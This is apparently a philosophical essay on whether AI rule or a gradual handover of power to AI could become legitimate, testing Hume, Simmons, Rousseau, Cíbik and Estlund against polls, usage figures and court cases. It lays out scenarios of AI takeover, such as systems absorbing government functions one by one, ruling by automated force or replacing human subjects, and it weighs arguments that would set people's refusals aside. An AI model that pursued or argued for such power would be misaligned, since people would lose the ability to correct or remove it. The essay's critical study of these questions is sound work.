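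Hume treated the general opinion of mankind as the final standard in morals, so he left less room than most later philosophers for the objection that people can be wrong about who has a right to rule. He wrote that power founded on injustice "becomes in time legal and obligatory". But he did not think custom alone could achieve this. In *Of the measures of allegiance*, he argued that the public interest first led people to perform the acts of submission that later became customary, and he concluded that the obligation to obey ends when a government largely ceases to serve that interest. In Hume's theory, then, the duty to obey comes from people's common interest, and acquiescence helps to decide whom they owe it to, though it never amounts to consent.

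### Could an AI ruler gain authority in this way?

Suppose an AI system has governed a country for 150 years, with peace, fair courts and enough for everyone to live on. Its subjects grew up under it and regard its rule as rightful. None of them consented to it, and their ancestors may not have either. On Hume's theory, they would probably owe it obedience. He wrote about human rulers, but he thought all of government existed to provide justice, and an AI system might be able to do that.

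Some recent philosophers also defend authority without consent. Wendt (2025) argued in *The Practice Account of Political Authority* that people have a natural right to take part in justifiable practices that secure basic justice and peace, and a duty to respect the same right in others. He thought this duty explains how the rules of such practices can give a state the power to impose duties. An AI government that upheld such practices might have the same power, though Wendt was writing about states.

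Wendt also raised a difficulty for theories that derive authority from the need for a state, and it applies to Hume as well. A state can function if enough people comply for any reason, including fear of punishment or laziness. So the need for government does not show that every person has a duty to obey. The same would be true of an AI government, even a good one.

Song's *Legitimacy as Affirmation* gave people's attitudes a larger role. He argued that citizens who support their state's basic political system because they believe it is just thereby give the state the right to rule them. They cannot consistently affirm a state and reject its rule, since ruling is what states do. Supporting a charity or a sports team has no such effect, because charities and teams do not govern anyone. By the same reasoning, a person who likes her AI assistant today has not given it the right to rule her,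 but an AI government might well gain that right from people who grew up under it and believed it was just. Critics of such views point out that regimes can win support in many ways, and an AI government that ran the schools and wrote the news would have more ways to do so than most.

Hume's account also assumes that rulers cannot hold power by force alone. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he argued that the governed always have force on their side because there are so many of them, so rulers have only opinion to support them. Even a despot who drove his subjects like animals had to persuade his own soldiers to follow him. An AI ruler that controlled automated weapons and police might not have to persuade anyone. People's acquiescence would then be much weaker evidence that its rule was tolerable, because the ruler could survive without it.

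Hume thought that authority perhaps ought never to become entirely uncontrollable, and that people keep a right to resist extreme tyranny under every form of government. Neither view rules out every handover to AI, since Hume accepted hereditary kings, whose subjects could not dismiss them at will. But those subjects could rise against a king if his rule became unbearable. Under an AI government that nobody could resist, people would have a right they could not use. People in Hume's time also had long experience of how human rulers go wrong, and nobody has such experience of AI rulers.

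### Setting up new rule

Even if an AI government could become rightful in time, that would not give anyone the right to set one up. In some legal systems, a person who openly occupies another's land for long enough can become its owner, but this does not give him permission to move in. Similarly, Hume's account of long possession explains why people may owe obedience to an established government, and at present the established governments are human.

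Hume considered a case close to handing control to AI, in which a legislature that has governed by the same system for centuries suddenly introduces a new constitution. He thought that few subjects would feel bound by it unless it clearly served the public good, and that the rest would feel free to return to the old one. He also had little admiration for nations that received a foreign ruler through a royal marriage or a will, which he compared to passing people on "like a dowry or a legacy". A government that gave its citizens an AI ruler without asking them would be open to the same criticism.

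Hume's remarks on slow change give a defender of gradual handover more support. He saw no clear boundary between trivial and fundamental laws, and thought it impossible to say exactly how far a legislature may go in altering a government. He wrote that a group that owns much of a country's property, but has only a small share of power under its constitution, can gradually stretch its authority until the balance of power matches the balance of property. His example was the House of Commons, and he did not call this a usurpation. An AI system that took over one function after another within an established government would also benefit from people's habit of obeying that government. On Hume's estimate, it might need far less than a century to seem rightful.

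But a change that meets little resistance may still be a bad one, and in Hume's theory people can ask at every stage whether it serves them. Keeping the old institutions can make this harder to judge, because residents may go on obeying a council that no longer decides anything. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends placing rules about AI in institutions that the public already recognises. It also calls for scheduled amendments and a way to petition for changes, with officials obliged to respond. These further measures matter on Hume's account because the public could still recognise a council after it had lost its real power.

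### Replacing the people who obey

Hume's theory gives even less support to an AI government that gradually replaced its human subjects. For Hume, people owe obedience because government protects them and keeps their society in order. If they became poorer and fewer under an AI government, and it no longer protected them, their reason to obey would disappear. Long submission could not restore it, because custom only settles which government people should obey, and the duty to obey comes from their interest in protection and order.

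Those who welcome succession could answer that society would continue with AI systems as its members, especially if Robin Hanson is right that they will be humanity's descendants. In a relevant passage of his essay, Hume imagined a human generation that left the world all at once and was replaced by another, as happens with silkworms and butterflies. The new generation could set up its own government without regard to its ancestors' laws. Because real generations overlap, the young have to conform to most of the existing constitution if government is to remain stable.

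If AI systems gradually replaced people, the two groups would also overlap. Courts, laws and offices might continue throughout, as Hanson expected when he imagined machines slowly taking over human roles. Hume's argument would give the AI systems a reason to keep those institutions while both groups lived under them, but it would not give humans a reason to accept being replaced. If AI systems had their own interests and the government served them, they might come to owe it allegiance, but the people it had stopped protecting would not.

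## When silence counts as agreement

People may keep quiet out of fear as well as contentment, as Hume's example of the usurper shows. Silence can still be a good way to agree, as it was for the six friends and their dinner. The argument from silence needs a test to tell such cases apart, and Simmons developed one from the example of a company meeting.

### The board meeting

At the end of a board meeting, the chairman announces that the next one will be on Tuesday instead of the usual Thursday, and that everyone must attend. He asks for objections, and nobody speaks. Simmons held that the members have consented, which gives the chairman the right to move the meeting and obliges them to come on Tuesday. He called their consent tacit only because they gave it by staying silent, and he thought it bound them as firmly as shouting "aye" would have.

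He gave five conditions under which a person's silence can be a sign of consent:

1. She knows that the situation calls for her to consent or refuse.
2. She has a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do it.
3. She knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for her.

The conditions on knowledge and timing rule out misunderstandings. A member who was asleep, or who thought she had until Friday to object, may have stayed silent without agreeing. The conditions on ease and consequences rule out silence from members who would object if they could. Simmons imagined a board where, by tradition, a member can object only by doing a perfect back handspring, and another where objectors go to prison because the chairman is also the local magistrate. Ordinary awkwardness does not invalidate consent,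 so a member who keeps quiet because the chairman might not give her a lift to the station has still agreed to the new time.

Edward's *Unintentional Consent* challenged the requirement that people know what they are doing. In his version of the example, one member is daydreaming when the chairman clearly makes his announcement and asks for objections. The others could fairly tell that member afterwards that he had consented and must come. Edward concluded that consent requires only that a person be responsible for giving the sign. He added that people who join a board might agree in advance that their silence will count, whatever they intend by it.

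The daydreamer is a good counterexample, but the case depends on a clear announcement and on the man having chosen to join the body. Edward also did not rule out that nobody can come under a political obligation through unintentional consent. So his argument applies better to inattentive officials than to inattentive citizens.

### The spread of AI

Nobody has asked the public whether AI systems should gain control over important decisions. Companies announce products and governments publish strategies, and a person can follow all of it without learning that anyone will take her silence as an answer. Hume's requirement that she believe the matter depends on her choice is unmet for the same reason. To meet Simmons's condition on knowledge, someone would have to propose which system would make which decisions, for how long, and whether people could take the power back.

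An election does not let voters object to a handover that no party has proposed or opposed, although a defender may argue that it gives everybody a time and an easy way to do so. Voters choose between parties on taxes, hospitals and schools together. In a referendum on a stated proposal, those who voted for it would consent expressly, and those who stayed at home would come close to tacit consent if they knew what the vote was about and that the result would stand.

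A gradual handover of control to AI also has no deadline for objecting, so nobody can tell whether a person who has not objected has agreed or is still making up her mind. There is a last moment at which an objection could stop the handover, but people may not notice it at the time. They might discover that it has passed only when they object and nothing happens.

The conditions that dissent be easy and do the dissenter little harm are easier to meet. Most people in democracies can write to a newspaper or a member of parliament without coming to harm, though an employee who criticises her firm's AI system may risk her job. Giving up AI altogether may do a person much more harm than speaking against it. A proposal that met both conditions would offer an easy way to refuse and leave those who refused no worse off. For example, a bank customer who declined an AI adviser would keep the human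 one on the same terms.

In the board meeting example, an objection might keep the meeting on Thursday. But suppose the chairman always records objections in the minutes and moves the meeting anyway. Simmons could say that the objectors have not consented, so the chairman has no right to bind them. Once the others learn that objecting achieves nothing, their silence also becomes harder to interpret, because some of them agree and some have given up. The silence of people who expect AI to spread regardless of what they say is hard to interpret for the same reason.

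### Permits and budgets in the town

At two of the town's six steps, the rules count silence as agreement. At the third step, the AI system's decision on a building permit stands unless a clerk objects. The clerks know that their silence lets the decision stand, but the rule sets no deadline for objecting. A resident who starts digging foundations on Monday cannot tell whether a clerk will object on Friday. A deadline of five working days would solve this.

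How easily a clerk can object depends on the number of permits. A clerk who receives three decisions a day can read them all, but if he receives three hundred, his silence may show only that he ran out of time. The town could employ more clerks, or have the system hold unusual cases until a clerk has reviewed them.

Even when all five conditions hold, the clerk's silence counts as agreement only to the permit in front of him. He acts for the town under powers the council gave him, and he cannot consent to the system itself on residents' behalf. A neighbour who will lose light to an extension cannot have consented by saying nothing either, because the rule gives her no chance to object.

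At the fifth step, the system's budget takes effect unless the council votes it down. The council is in much the same position as Simmons's board. It wrote the rule, knows what its silence will do, and can object by an ordinary vote before the budget starts. A councillor who lets a budget through because she was daydreaming resembles Edward's board member. It seems fair to hold her to the result, because listening is part of the job she accepted.

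Councillors might still let through a budget they disliked if rejecting it would leave the town unable to pay its staff, and that could spoil their consent. Spain's constitution deals with a similar problem by extending the old budget automatically until parliament approves a new one. With a rule like that, the council's silence could be real tacit consent to each budget.

The residents have not consented in this way. The notice on the town's website told them about the change but did not invite objections or explain what silence would mean. The council could write to every household, describe the proposal in plain words, enclose a reply card, name a closing date and promise to keep the old procedure if residents rejected the new one. On Simmons's account, people who threw the letter away unread would still not have consented. On Edward's, they might have if not reading it was their own fault.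 The council would also need to write again before the sixth step, because a letter about the fifth would not cover it.

### What courts have made of silence

An old legal maxim holds that a person who keeps silent consents, but its longer form adds that this is so only if he could have spoken and had a duty to. Contract law is usually reluctant to find such a duty. In the English case *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), an uncle offered to buy his nephew's horse and wrote that he would consider it his if he heard no more. The nephew did not reply. An auctioneer sold the horse to someone else by mistake, and the uncle sued the auctioneer and lost. The court held that the uncle had no right to make his nephew write back to avoid a sale.

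Past dealings can make silence count as agreement. In *Hobbs v. Massasoit Whip Co.* (1893), a company had several times accepted and paid for eel skins from the same supplier. When it kept another delivery for months without responding, a Massachusetts court ruled that it had to pay, because the supplier could reasonably take its silence as acceptance.

Suppose a company wrote to every household in a country, saying that anyone who did not reply by the first of May agreed to let its AI system manage their savings. The letter would give notice, a deadline and an easy way to refuse, but silence still wouldn't count as agreement, because the company, like the uncle, has no authority to decide what other people's silence means. Simmons's chairman has some of that authority because the members belong to a board whose meetings he runs. Simmons's five conditions assume such a relationship.

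A legislature has more authority than a company to set such a rule. Since 2020, English law has treated most adults as willing to donate their organs after death unless they have recorded a decision not to. The government publicised the change, and anyone can refuse at no cost. A parliament could pass a similar law about AI, but on Simmons's account people who never heard of it would not have consented. The organ rule also lets people change their minds at any time in their lives, which a handover would not.

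International courts accept silence more readily, at least from states. In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Temple of Preah Vihear (Cambodia v. Thailand)* (1962), both countries claimed an ancient temple on their border. A 1904 treaty had set the border in that area along the watershed, but a map that French officers drew soon afterwards put the temple in Cambodia, which France then ruled. The French sent copies to the government of Siam, as Thailand was then called, which asked for more. In 1930, a Siamese prince visited the temple, and a French official received him there under the French flag. Siam did not protest for decades. The court concluded that Siam had accepted the map, and awarded the temple to Cambodia.

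Thailand had strenuously denied doing so, as Roth (2023) recounts in *The Incident of 1911*. Koo (1962) wrote in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Wellington Koo* that neither the facts nor the law could support the grounds of the judgment.

The judgment partly helps defenders of the handover, because the court held Siam to its silence even though nobody had told it that silence would count or given it a deadline. The court thought the circumstances called for a reaction within a reasonable time. But Siam's government was responsible for defending its borders, and it had the map. An ordinary person has no comparable duty to study the spread of AI and protest against it. A parliament arguably does, so a rule like the court's would count more heavily against governments that ignored the matter than against their citizens.

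The published digest of the International Court of Justice case also distinguishes acquiescence from estoppel, a rule that stops a party from going back on its words or conduct when another party has relied on them. For estoppel to apply, a party must have said or done something that others could reasonably rely on. The silence of people who were never asked does not meet that requirement, even if AI companies argue that they invested large sums in reliance on it.

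### Rousseau's free people

For the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the central condition was instead the freedom to oppose. He argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that rulers' commands can pass for the people's will so long as the Sovereign, his term for the people as a whole when they make law, is free to oppose them and does not. He thought old laws keep their force in the same way, because a people that could repeal a law and leaves it alone continually confirms it.

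A law can survive because nobody has looked at it for years, or because, as Locke observed, people are slow to correct even the faults they admit. Rousseau was therefore too generous in thinking that only the excellence of old laws could have preserved them for so long.

Rousseau saw how rulers could abuse the argument from silence. A ruler can prevent the people from assembling and exploit "a silence he does not allow to be broken", counting everyone who is afraid to speak as a supporter. The decemvirs, ten Roman magistrates who were elected for one year and kept on for a second, tried to hold on to power by forbidding assemblies. Rousseau's remedy was to hold assemblies on fixed dates without a summons, so that a ruler could stop them only by openly breaking the law. Each would begin with two separate votes, on whether to keep the present form of government and on whether to leave it in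 the hands of those now in charge. He thought that stronger governments called for more frequent assemblies.

The town could hold such a meeting every year. Residents would vote first on whether to have an AI system decide permits and propose budgets at all, and then on whether to keep the present one. The second vote would be especially useful after the supplier installed a new version. These votes would be express consent, but they would also give some meaning to the silence between meetings, because everyone would know when they could next say no.

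An empty hall would still be hard to interpret. Rousseau observed that under a bad government nobody attends assemblies, because people foresee that the general will won't prevail. Voters would also need a workable alternative. If the town had dismissed its clerks and lost its paper records, voting against the system would mean closing the permit office, so the council would need to keep a few clerks who could take over.

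Rousseau's argument cannot justify a handover. He thought that the people could revoke any law, including the social compact itself, and that a will cannot bind itself for the future. A people that simply promised to obey would cease to be a people. Someone could object that individuals bind themselves by promises every day. But even then, silence would count as consent only if the people were free to oppose their rulers. After a handover, people could still assemble and vote, but the AI systems could ignore the result, so the people's silence would no longer show that they agreed.

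His standards are hard for ordinary governments to meet, too. He denied that representatives could make law for the people, so he would not have treated the council's silence as the residents' silence. Few modern democrats would go that far. He did allow representatives to carry out laws, so his objection would not apply to the clerks who check permits.

### Cíbik's case for the absence of dissent

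If Simmons is right, almost no government has its people's tacit consent. A defender may ask why AI should have to pass a test that human governments fail. *Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Matej Cíbik, 2022) defends a more lenient standard. It defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent, rather than residence in a country, and argues that this kind of consent can be a key part of legitimacy.

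Cíbik had illustrated the idea in a short post for the Centre for Ethics at the University of Pardubice. After the murder of the Slovak journalist Ján Kuciak and his fiancée in 2018, more than a hundred thousand people protested, and the prime minister, Robert Fico, resigned. Fico had won a fair election, the next one was already scheduled, most of the protesters had not voted for the ruling parties, and there was no threat of revolution. Cíbik argued that the protests worked anyway because political societies need their citizens' trust and cooperation as well as laws and elections. When many people turn from tacit consent to active dissent, a government loses legitimacy even though nothing has changed legally.

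This account has several advantages. It explains how a government's standing can rise and fall between elections. It does not depend on people being able to leave, so Hume's ship example has less force against it. The passenger would only need to be able to complain to the master. It also keeps elections but requires more than voting. Cibik argued in *Democratic legitimacy in two steps* that the people must accept the electoral system itself, and that otherwise they are likely to experience even a just and benevolent system as oppressive.

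A defender of gradual handover could apply this to AI. People in democracies can march, strike, boycott and vote, and have brought down prime ministers this way. If they have not used these means against the growing role of AI, on this view its role has some legitimacy, even though nobody gave them a proposal and a deadline for objecting.

The argument works best where people know whom to oppose. The Slovak protesters knew which man they wanted out of which office. People have a much less clear target when a council buys software, and no single official is responsible for the total effect of thousands of such purchases.

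People may also stay quiet because of faults in the system. Austrup and Bech-Pedersen argue that a wish not to take part in politics cannot support a system's legitimacy if the system's own defects produced that wish. One example is a resident who stopped going to council meetings because the council never listened. Cozzaglio (2021), in *Legitimacy between Acceptance and Acceptability*, also ties legitimacy to what subjects believe, but requires that their beliefs be coherent, respond to facts and to politics, and pass through public debate. On such a view, a population that had barely discussed AI rule could not make it legitimate by putting up with it.

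On Cíbik's account, protest forced Fico to resign because a government needs people to cooperate with it. An AI ruler with automated police might not need that cooperation, so the same protest would achieve much less. Cíbik also holds that people can withdraw tacit consent at any time, so their silence before a handover would not legitimise AI rule after they had turned against it. Cíbik's view therefore supports delegation more than AI rule, especially where AI has been in public use for years, the press is free to criticise it, and an elected official can remove it.

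### Whether people have been silent

Public objections to AI continued after the 2023 petition for a moratorium on some AI research. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the risks of advanced AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be developed safely and "strong public buy-in". The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did tens of thousands of other people. The condition of public buy-in comes close to requiring the consent that the argument from silence assumes people have already given.

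The institute also released a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64 percent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, and 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible. The 64 percent combines people who would accept superhuman AI on conditions with people who would never accept it. The institute was campaigning for a ban when it commissioned the poll, which is a reason to look for other evidence.

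In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults more broadly whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned, more excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Neither concern nor approval amounts to a decision to refuse or consent.

Most people in the two samples had probably never signed a petition or written to a politician about AI, so an observer who counted their silence as agreement would have been wrong about many of them. Polls cannot replace a vote, because respondents do not know that anyone will treat their answers as a decision, but they can show that presuming consent is unsafe. It is a separate question how many objectors it would take to defeat a claim that a whole society has consented.

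### Refusals that may not count

A defender could accept all this and argue that some objections have no moral effect. The philosopher David Estlund made an argument of this kind with his idea of normative consent. Most people accept that consent given under duress is void. Estlund proposed that refusal is also void when a person has a moral duty to consent, which leaves her in the same position as if she had agreed.

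Estlund's best-known example is a plane crash. A flight attendant tells an unhurt passenger to help the wounded, and he refuses. Estlund thought the passenger is under her authority anyway, because it would be wrong of him not to accept it. Estlund extended the idea to the state through an analogy with juries. A trial system cannot work if people take justice into their own hands, so they have a duty to accept its authority.

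Applied to AI, the argument would be that if AI systems would govern much better than people and prevent millions of deaths, it would be wrong to refuse them control. The refusals of those who signed the 2025 statement would therefore not count. If this argument worked, no poll or petition could be a reason against a handover.

Frank's *Against Normative Consent* objects that normative consent faces a dilemma. One side of it is that the duty behind normative consent sometimes already requires what the consent would require. People already have a duty not to kill one another for pleasure, for example, so a further duty to consent to an arrangement against it would be pointless. Likewise, if people already had a duty to obey the state, consent would add nothing, and Estlund would still have to explain where that duty came from.

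Otherwise the duty is less specific, and people can choose how to meet it. Frank imagined neighbours who have agreed to lend each other one garden tool a month without settling which. Each neighbour must agree to lend something, but he may lend a rake and keep his hedge trimmer. In the same way, a general duty to support justice or help others would not oblige anyone to accept any particular authority.

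Estlund partly answers the charge that consent would be superfluous. He thinks a promise to obey has a value of its own, because it assures others that a person will comply even when she could get away with disobeying. Frank replies that this leaves open what follows if someone fails to make a promise she ought to have made. She may have done wrong by refusing, but this does not obviously put her under the obligations she refused.

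The dilemma is harder to escape when defending a handover than when defending a state. If people have a duty to prevent deaths that AI could prevent, they can meet it by letting AI systems diagnose diseases and run ambulance services, while keeping the power to switch them off. To show that refusing a handover was wrong, a defender would have to show that people could not meet this duty without one. That would be an argument about the benefits of AI rule, and it would have to succeed before anyone's refusal could be set aside.

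Estlund's example does suggest that an AI system might sometimes have authority over a person who objects to it. If an AI dispatcher were coordinating the rescue after an earthquake, an uninjured driver who refused to move his lorry for an ambulance would be much like the passenger on the plane. But the dispatcher's authority would end with the emergency, and the people who put it in charge could remove it sooner.

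## Whether using AI is a way of consenting to its rule

One advantage of the argument from use over the argument from silence is that it starts from something people do. A person who opens a chatbot does so by choice and knows that she is dealing with an AI system. The doubtful premise is that by using it she consents to the control it gains. Locke similarly held that a traveller on the highway tacitly consents to the government's rule, and Simmons thought he had confused two different kinds of act.

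### Signs of consent and acts that imply it

Simmons used "sign of consent" to mean an act that expresses an intention to consent because of its setting and the conventions that apply there. Raising a hand when the chair asks who is in favour is an example. A chatbot user does consent to a few things in this way, such as changes to her sentences when she asks the program to rewrite a letter. But no convention makes her request a sign of consent to being governed by AI.

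Conventions about what counts as consent can change. Simmons accepted that almost any act could express consent against the right background. If a country held a vote on AI government and let people vote yes by opening an account, then opening one would be a sign of consent, at least for those who knew it counted as a vote.

Other acts imply consent without being consent, and Simmons found three ways this can happen. In one, the act shows that a person would have consented if asked. A woman who lets AI systems plan her holidays, choose her investments and answer her letters might well say yes if a pollster asked whether AI should run the health service. But her habits are weak evidence of this, since she could be happy with an AI travel agent and appalled by an AI judge. Even if she would say yes, that would be only hypothetical consent, which is no substitute for asking her.

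An act can also imply consent because it would be pointless, or very stupid, unless the person were ready to consent. Simmons gave the example of a man who explains at length that only an idiot would refuse to be governed by the government. Campaigning for AI rule would likewise imply a readiness to vote for it in a referendum. Most uses of AI make sense without any such readiness. For example, a member of parliament who wants strict limits on AI can still use a chatbot to check the spelling in a bill.

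Finally, an act can bind a person as if she had consented. Someone who joins a baseball game may never have agreed to obey the umpire, but he cannot fairly stay on base after the umpire calls him out. Simmons thought that Locke's traveller belonged in this category, and that he might be bound by fairness or gratitude for the benefits he took from the government, rather than by consent. This is the most promising version of the argument for a defender of the handover, and it depends on the principle of fair play.

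Several philosophers had argued that a person who votes consents to the political system. Simmons replied that the average voter probably registers and votes with no intention of consenting to anything. He also quoted Jeremy Bentham's joke about a judge who had assured the English that no laws bound them except by their "virtual consent". In Bentham's version, the ruler of Morocco tells his people the same thing, and explains that he makes all the laws as their virtual representative. Voting looks much more like consent than using a chatbot does, so if voting is not consent to a political system, using a chatbot is hardly consent to rule by AI.

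### The notice at the park gate

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that people could consent while acting for some other purpose. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* summarizes his example of a park with a notice saying that everyone who enters must keep certain rules. A visitor who has read the notice consents to the rules even if she goes in only to enjoy herself. For Raz, a person consents when she acts, or fails to act, in the belief that this will change somebody's rights or duties, that it will do so because she has that belief, and that onlookers will understand it that way. Her purpose doesn't matter, as it didn't for Puryear at the port in Barbados.

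Raz's account also helps the defender. Simmons held that consent in the strict sense is always consent to what another person does. Raz replied that people can also consent to somebody's holding a position or to the imposing of duties. A handover would give AI systems a position, so on Raz's view it is at least something people can consent to.

The chatbot user lacks the visitor's belief. She does not think that opening the program changes who has the right to govern, and neither does anyone watching her. Suppose a company tried to create that belief by adding a line to its sign-in page saying that everyone who continues accepts its systems' right to set the country's taxes. Most users would take this for a joke or a mistake, so they would not believe that continuing had that effect. A few might take it seriously, but the company would have no more authority to set such a condition than a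 park owner has to make rules for the town outside the park.

### What the usage figures count

In September 2026, OpenAI put the number of people who use ChatGPT every week at 1.2 billion. That is nearly twice the number who voted in India's 2024 general election, the largest in history, but only about one person in seven worldwide. Even though some of the others use rival products, anyone who counts ChatGPT's users as consenting to AI rule would still have to explain what entitles those users to decide for everybody else.

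A weekly user figure counts anyone who used the product at least once in the week. A pupil who asked one question about photosynthesis counts as much as a programmer who works with it all day. The figure does not record what people wanted, whether they believed the answer, or whether they could have got it another way.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks, and in 2026 about a fifth said yes. This share of firms is a poor guide to how many people use AI, and one respondent answers for the whole business. A bakery that used AI to write a photo caption and a bank that let AI approve its loans would both count as users. The share of firms or people using AI can also rise without anyone choosing it, when a software maker adds AI to a word processor or search page that people already use.

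### Agreeing to terms by using a service

Some legal agreements already treat use as consent. The terms OpenAI published for individual users in December 2024 stated that people agree to them by using its services, and must stop using the services if they do not accept a later change. Many online companies have similar terms.

American courts do not always treat using a website as accepting its terms. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a man sued a bookseller for cancelling his order for two cheap tablet computers. The bookseller argued that he had accepted its terms by using its website, which linked to them at the bottom of every page. The federal appeals court for the western states disagreed, because nothing on the site required him to show that he agreed, and he had no reason to know that browsing would count as agreement. In *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), the appeals court in New York held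 that a passenger had accepted Uber's terms by registering, because a clear notice on the screen said that registering meant accepting them. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the western court held in a divided decision that a woman had not accepted a fitness company's terms by signing up on its website, because the notices were either too inconspicuous or too loosely tied to the buttons she had clicked.

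So courts look for a notice that a reasonable person would see and an act that clearly shows agreement. This resembles Raz's test, except that it depends on what the user should have known instead of what she believed. Using AI without notice that doing so will count as consent resembles Nguyen's browsing.

A defender could point out that the law binds people who click on a clear notice without reading the terms behind it. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though reading it would have taken about half an hour. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service, which included clauses allowing NameDrop to pass users'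 data to the National Security Agency and to their employers, and requiring users to pay for the service with their first-born child. Ninety-eight percent of the students missed these clauses, and 93 percent agreed to the terms.

Nobody thinks the students who accepted NameDrop's terms owed it a child. Courts hold people to unread terms partly because business would be very slow otherwise, and they can do so fairly because the terms mostly cover what a customer might expect, such as refunds and where to bring a complaint. A clause that gave AI systems lasting power over the country would be more like the clause about the child.

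The real terms contain nothing like this. OpenAI's mostly covered accounts, payment, ownership of what users write, limits on the company's liability and disputes. OpenAI also warned users not to rely on the system's answers as their only source of facts or in place of professional advice, so it was not asking them to accept the system as an authority.

### Whether use shows approval

A defender may give up on formal consent and argue that using AI at least shows approval. Polls find Americans more worried than excited about AI, but the defender would say that paying for a chatbot every month is better evidence of what a person wants than a poll answer. There is some truth in this. Approval is not consent, but it would make a gradual handover look much less like an imposition.

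People often put up with parts of a product because they want the rest. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) used people's choices to estimate how much they would pay to avoid certain features of AI assistants. They would pay $11.20 a month to stop humans from reviewing their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their data out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, the price of avoiding human review rose to $15.24. The estimates cover only people who would choose some plan, so even willing customers disliked conditions that they might accept in order to use the product.

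People may also use a product that they wish did not exist. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. TikTok users valued four weeks of access at an average of $55 if everyone else kept using it, and $39 if fewer others on campus did. But they would have paid an average of $24 to have TikTok switched off for four weeks for everyone on their campus, including themselves. With the minority of students who did not use TikTok included, that average rose to $43.

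The students most often said they used something they wished everyone would lose because they feared missing out. A student who leaves TikTok alone loses touch with what her friends are watching and talking about, but if everybody leaves, there is much less to miss. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), the journal article on the experiment, concluded that TikTok and Instagram benefit customers by the usual measure, but that the result turns negative once it includes the harm to people who don't use them. A newsletter article, *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, reported that the platforms made 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users worse off. Those figures are second-hand, but if they are roughly right, the number of active users would have been a poor guide to how many people were glad TikTok existed.

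People use AI for many things that have nothing to do with their friends, but they may still feel pressure to use it similar to the pressure to join a social network. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), by three of the same economists and two others, reports main experiments with 1,992 parents of teenagers. The parents said how much they would pay for their child to have a three-month subscription to a leading AI model, worth $60, if 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the other teenagers in their state used AI. A parent whose figure was higher than a randomly drawn sum received the subscription, and the others received the money.

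Parents would pay over 60 percent more when 80 percent of other teenagers used AI than when 20 percent did. Some of them also heard about a field experiment in which pupils who had used AI without restrictions scored nearly 20 percent lower on a later test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about what AI does to children's reasoning, but they were willing to pay about as much as before. Of these parents, 57 percent said they would prefer a world in which no students could use AI, compared with 44 percent of those who had heard only about the benefits.

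A warning that turned parents against AI in schools did not stop them from wanting it for their own children. Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits* reported that 20 percent of the parents who supported a ban but let their child use AI feared the child would fall behind. Someone who looked only at what these parents bought would have concluded that the warning had not affected them.

The results do not show that all use of AI is reluctant. In the group that heard only about the benefits, most parents did not want a ban. Parents would pay about $11 more for AI when use by other teenagers was at its highest level than when it was at its lowest. Even at the lowest level, they would pay roughly three-fifths as much, so they valued AI for itself as well as for keeping up. The study also concerned parents choosing for teenagers, a group with obvious reasons to worry about school marks.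 There may be many adults who would be just as content if nobody else used AI, and their use is better evidence of approval. But counting users does not distinguish these adults from the parents who would prefer a ban.

Using AI can also harm other users. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann and Akçay, 2026) and *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2024) describe models in which people adopt AI for individually good reasons but end up collectively worse off.

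### Use that an employer requires

Some people use AI because their employer has told them to. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, the head of the online shopping company Shopify, told his staff that using AI was now a basic expectation of everyone. He added questions about it to performance reviews and required teams to explain why AI could not do the work before they could hire. Later that year, Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had given his engineers a week to start using AI coding tools and had fired some who had no good reason for not doing so.

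These two cases from technology firms show that a count of AI users can include people who would lose their jobs if they stopped using it. These people's use of AI does not show that they approve of it, just as wearing a uniform does not show that a waiter likes it. The cases do not show how common such orders are.

A defender could say that the engineers consented when they took the job, and in a sense they did. An employee agrees to follow reasonable instructions about her work, normally including which tools to use. But that agreement is with her employer and covers only her work. If the firm later let an AI system decide whom to dismiss, she might reasonably say that she had never agreed to that. Her contract also could not give the system power over anyone outside the firm.

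### Whether users owe something in fairness

The defender's best remaining reply is that people who take the benefits of AI owe it compliance whether or not they approve or have agreed to anything, just as a baseball player owes it to the other players to accept the umpire's calls. This reply rests on the principle of fair play, which H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls developed. The principle holds that when people restrict their own freedom to make a joint scheme work, anyone who accepts the benefits owes it to the others to do his part.

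Robert Nozick argued against the principle by imagining a neighbourhood whose residents find a public address system and use it to entertain one another. Each resident runs it for one day, playing records and telling stories. One man has sometimes opened his window and enjoyed the broadcasts, and after 138 days his turn comes. Nozick denied that the man has to give up a day, because he might prefer having neither the entertainment nor the duty to having both. More generally, Nozick thought that nobody can give people benefits they didn't ask for, such as books thrown into their houses, and then demand payment.

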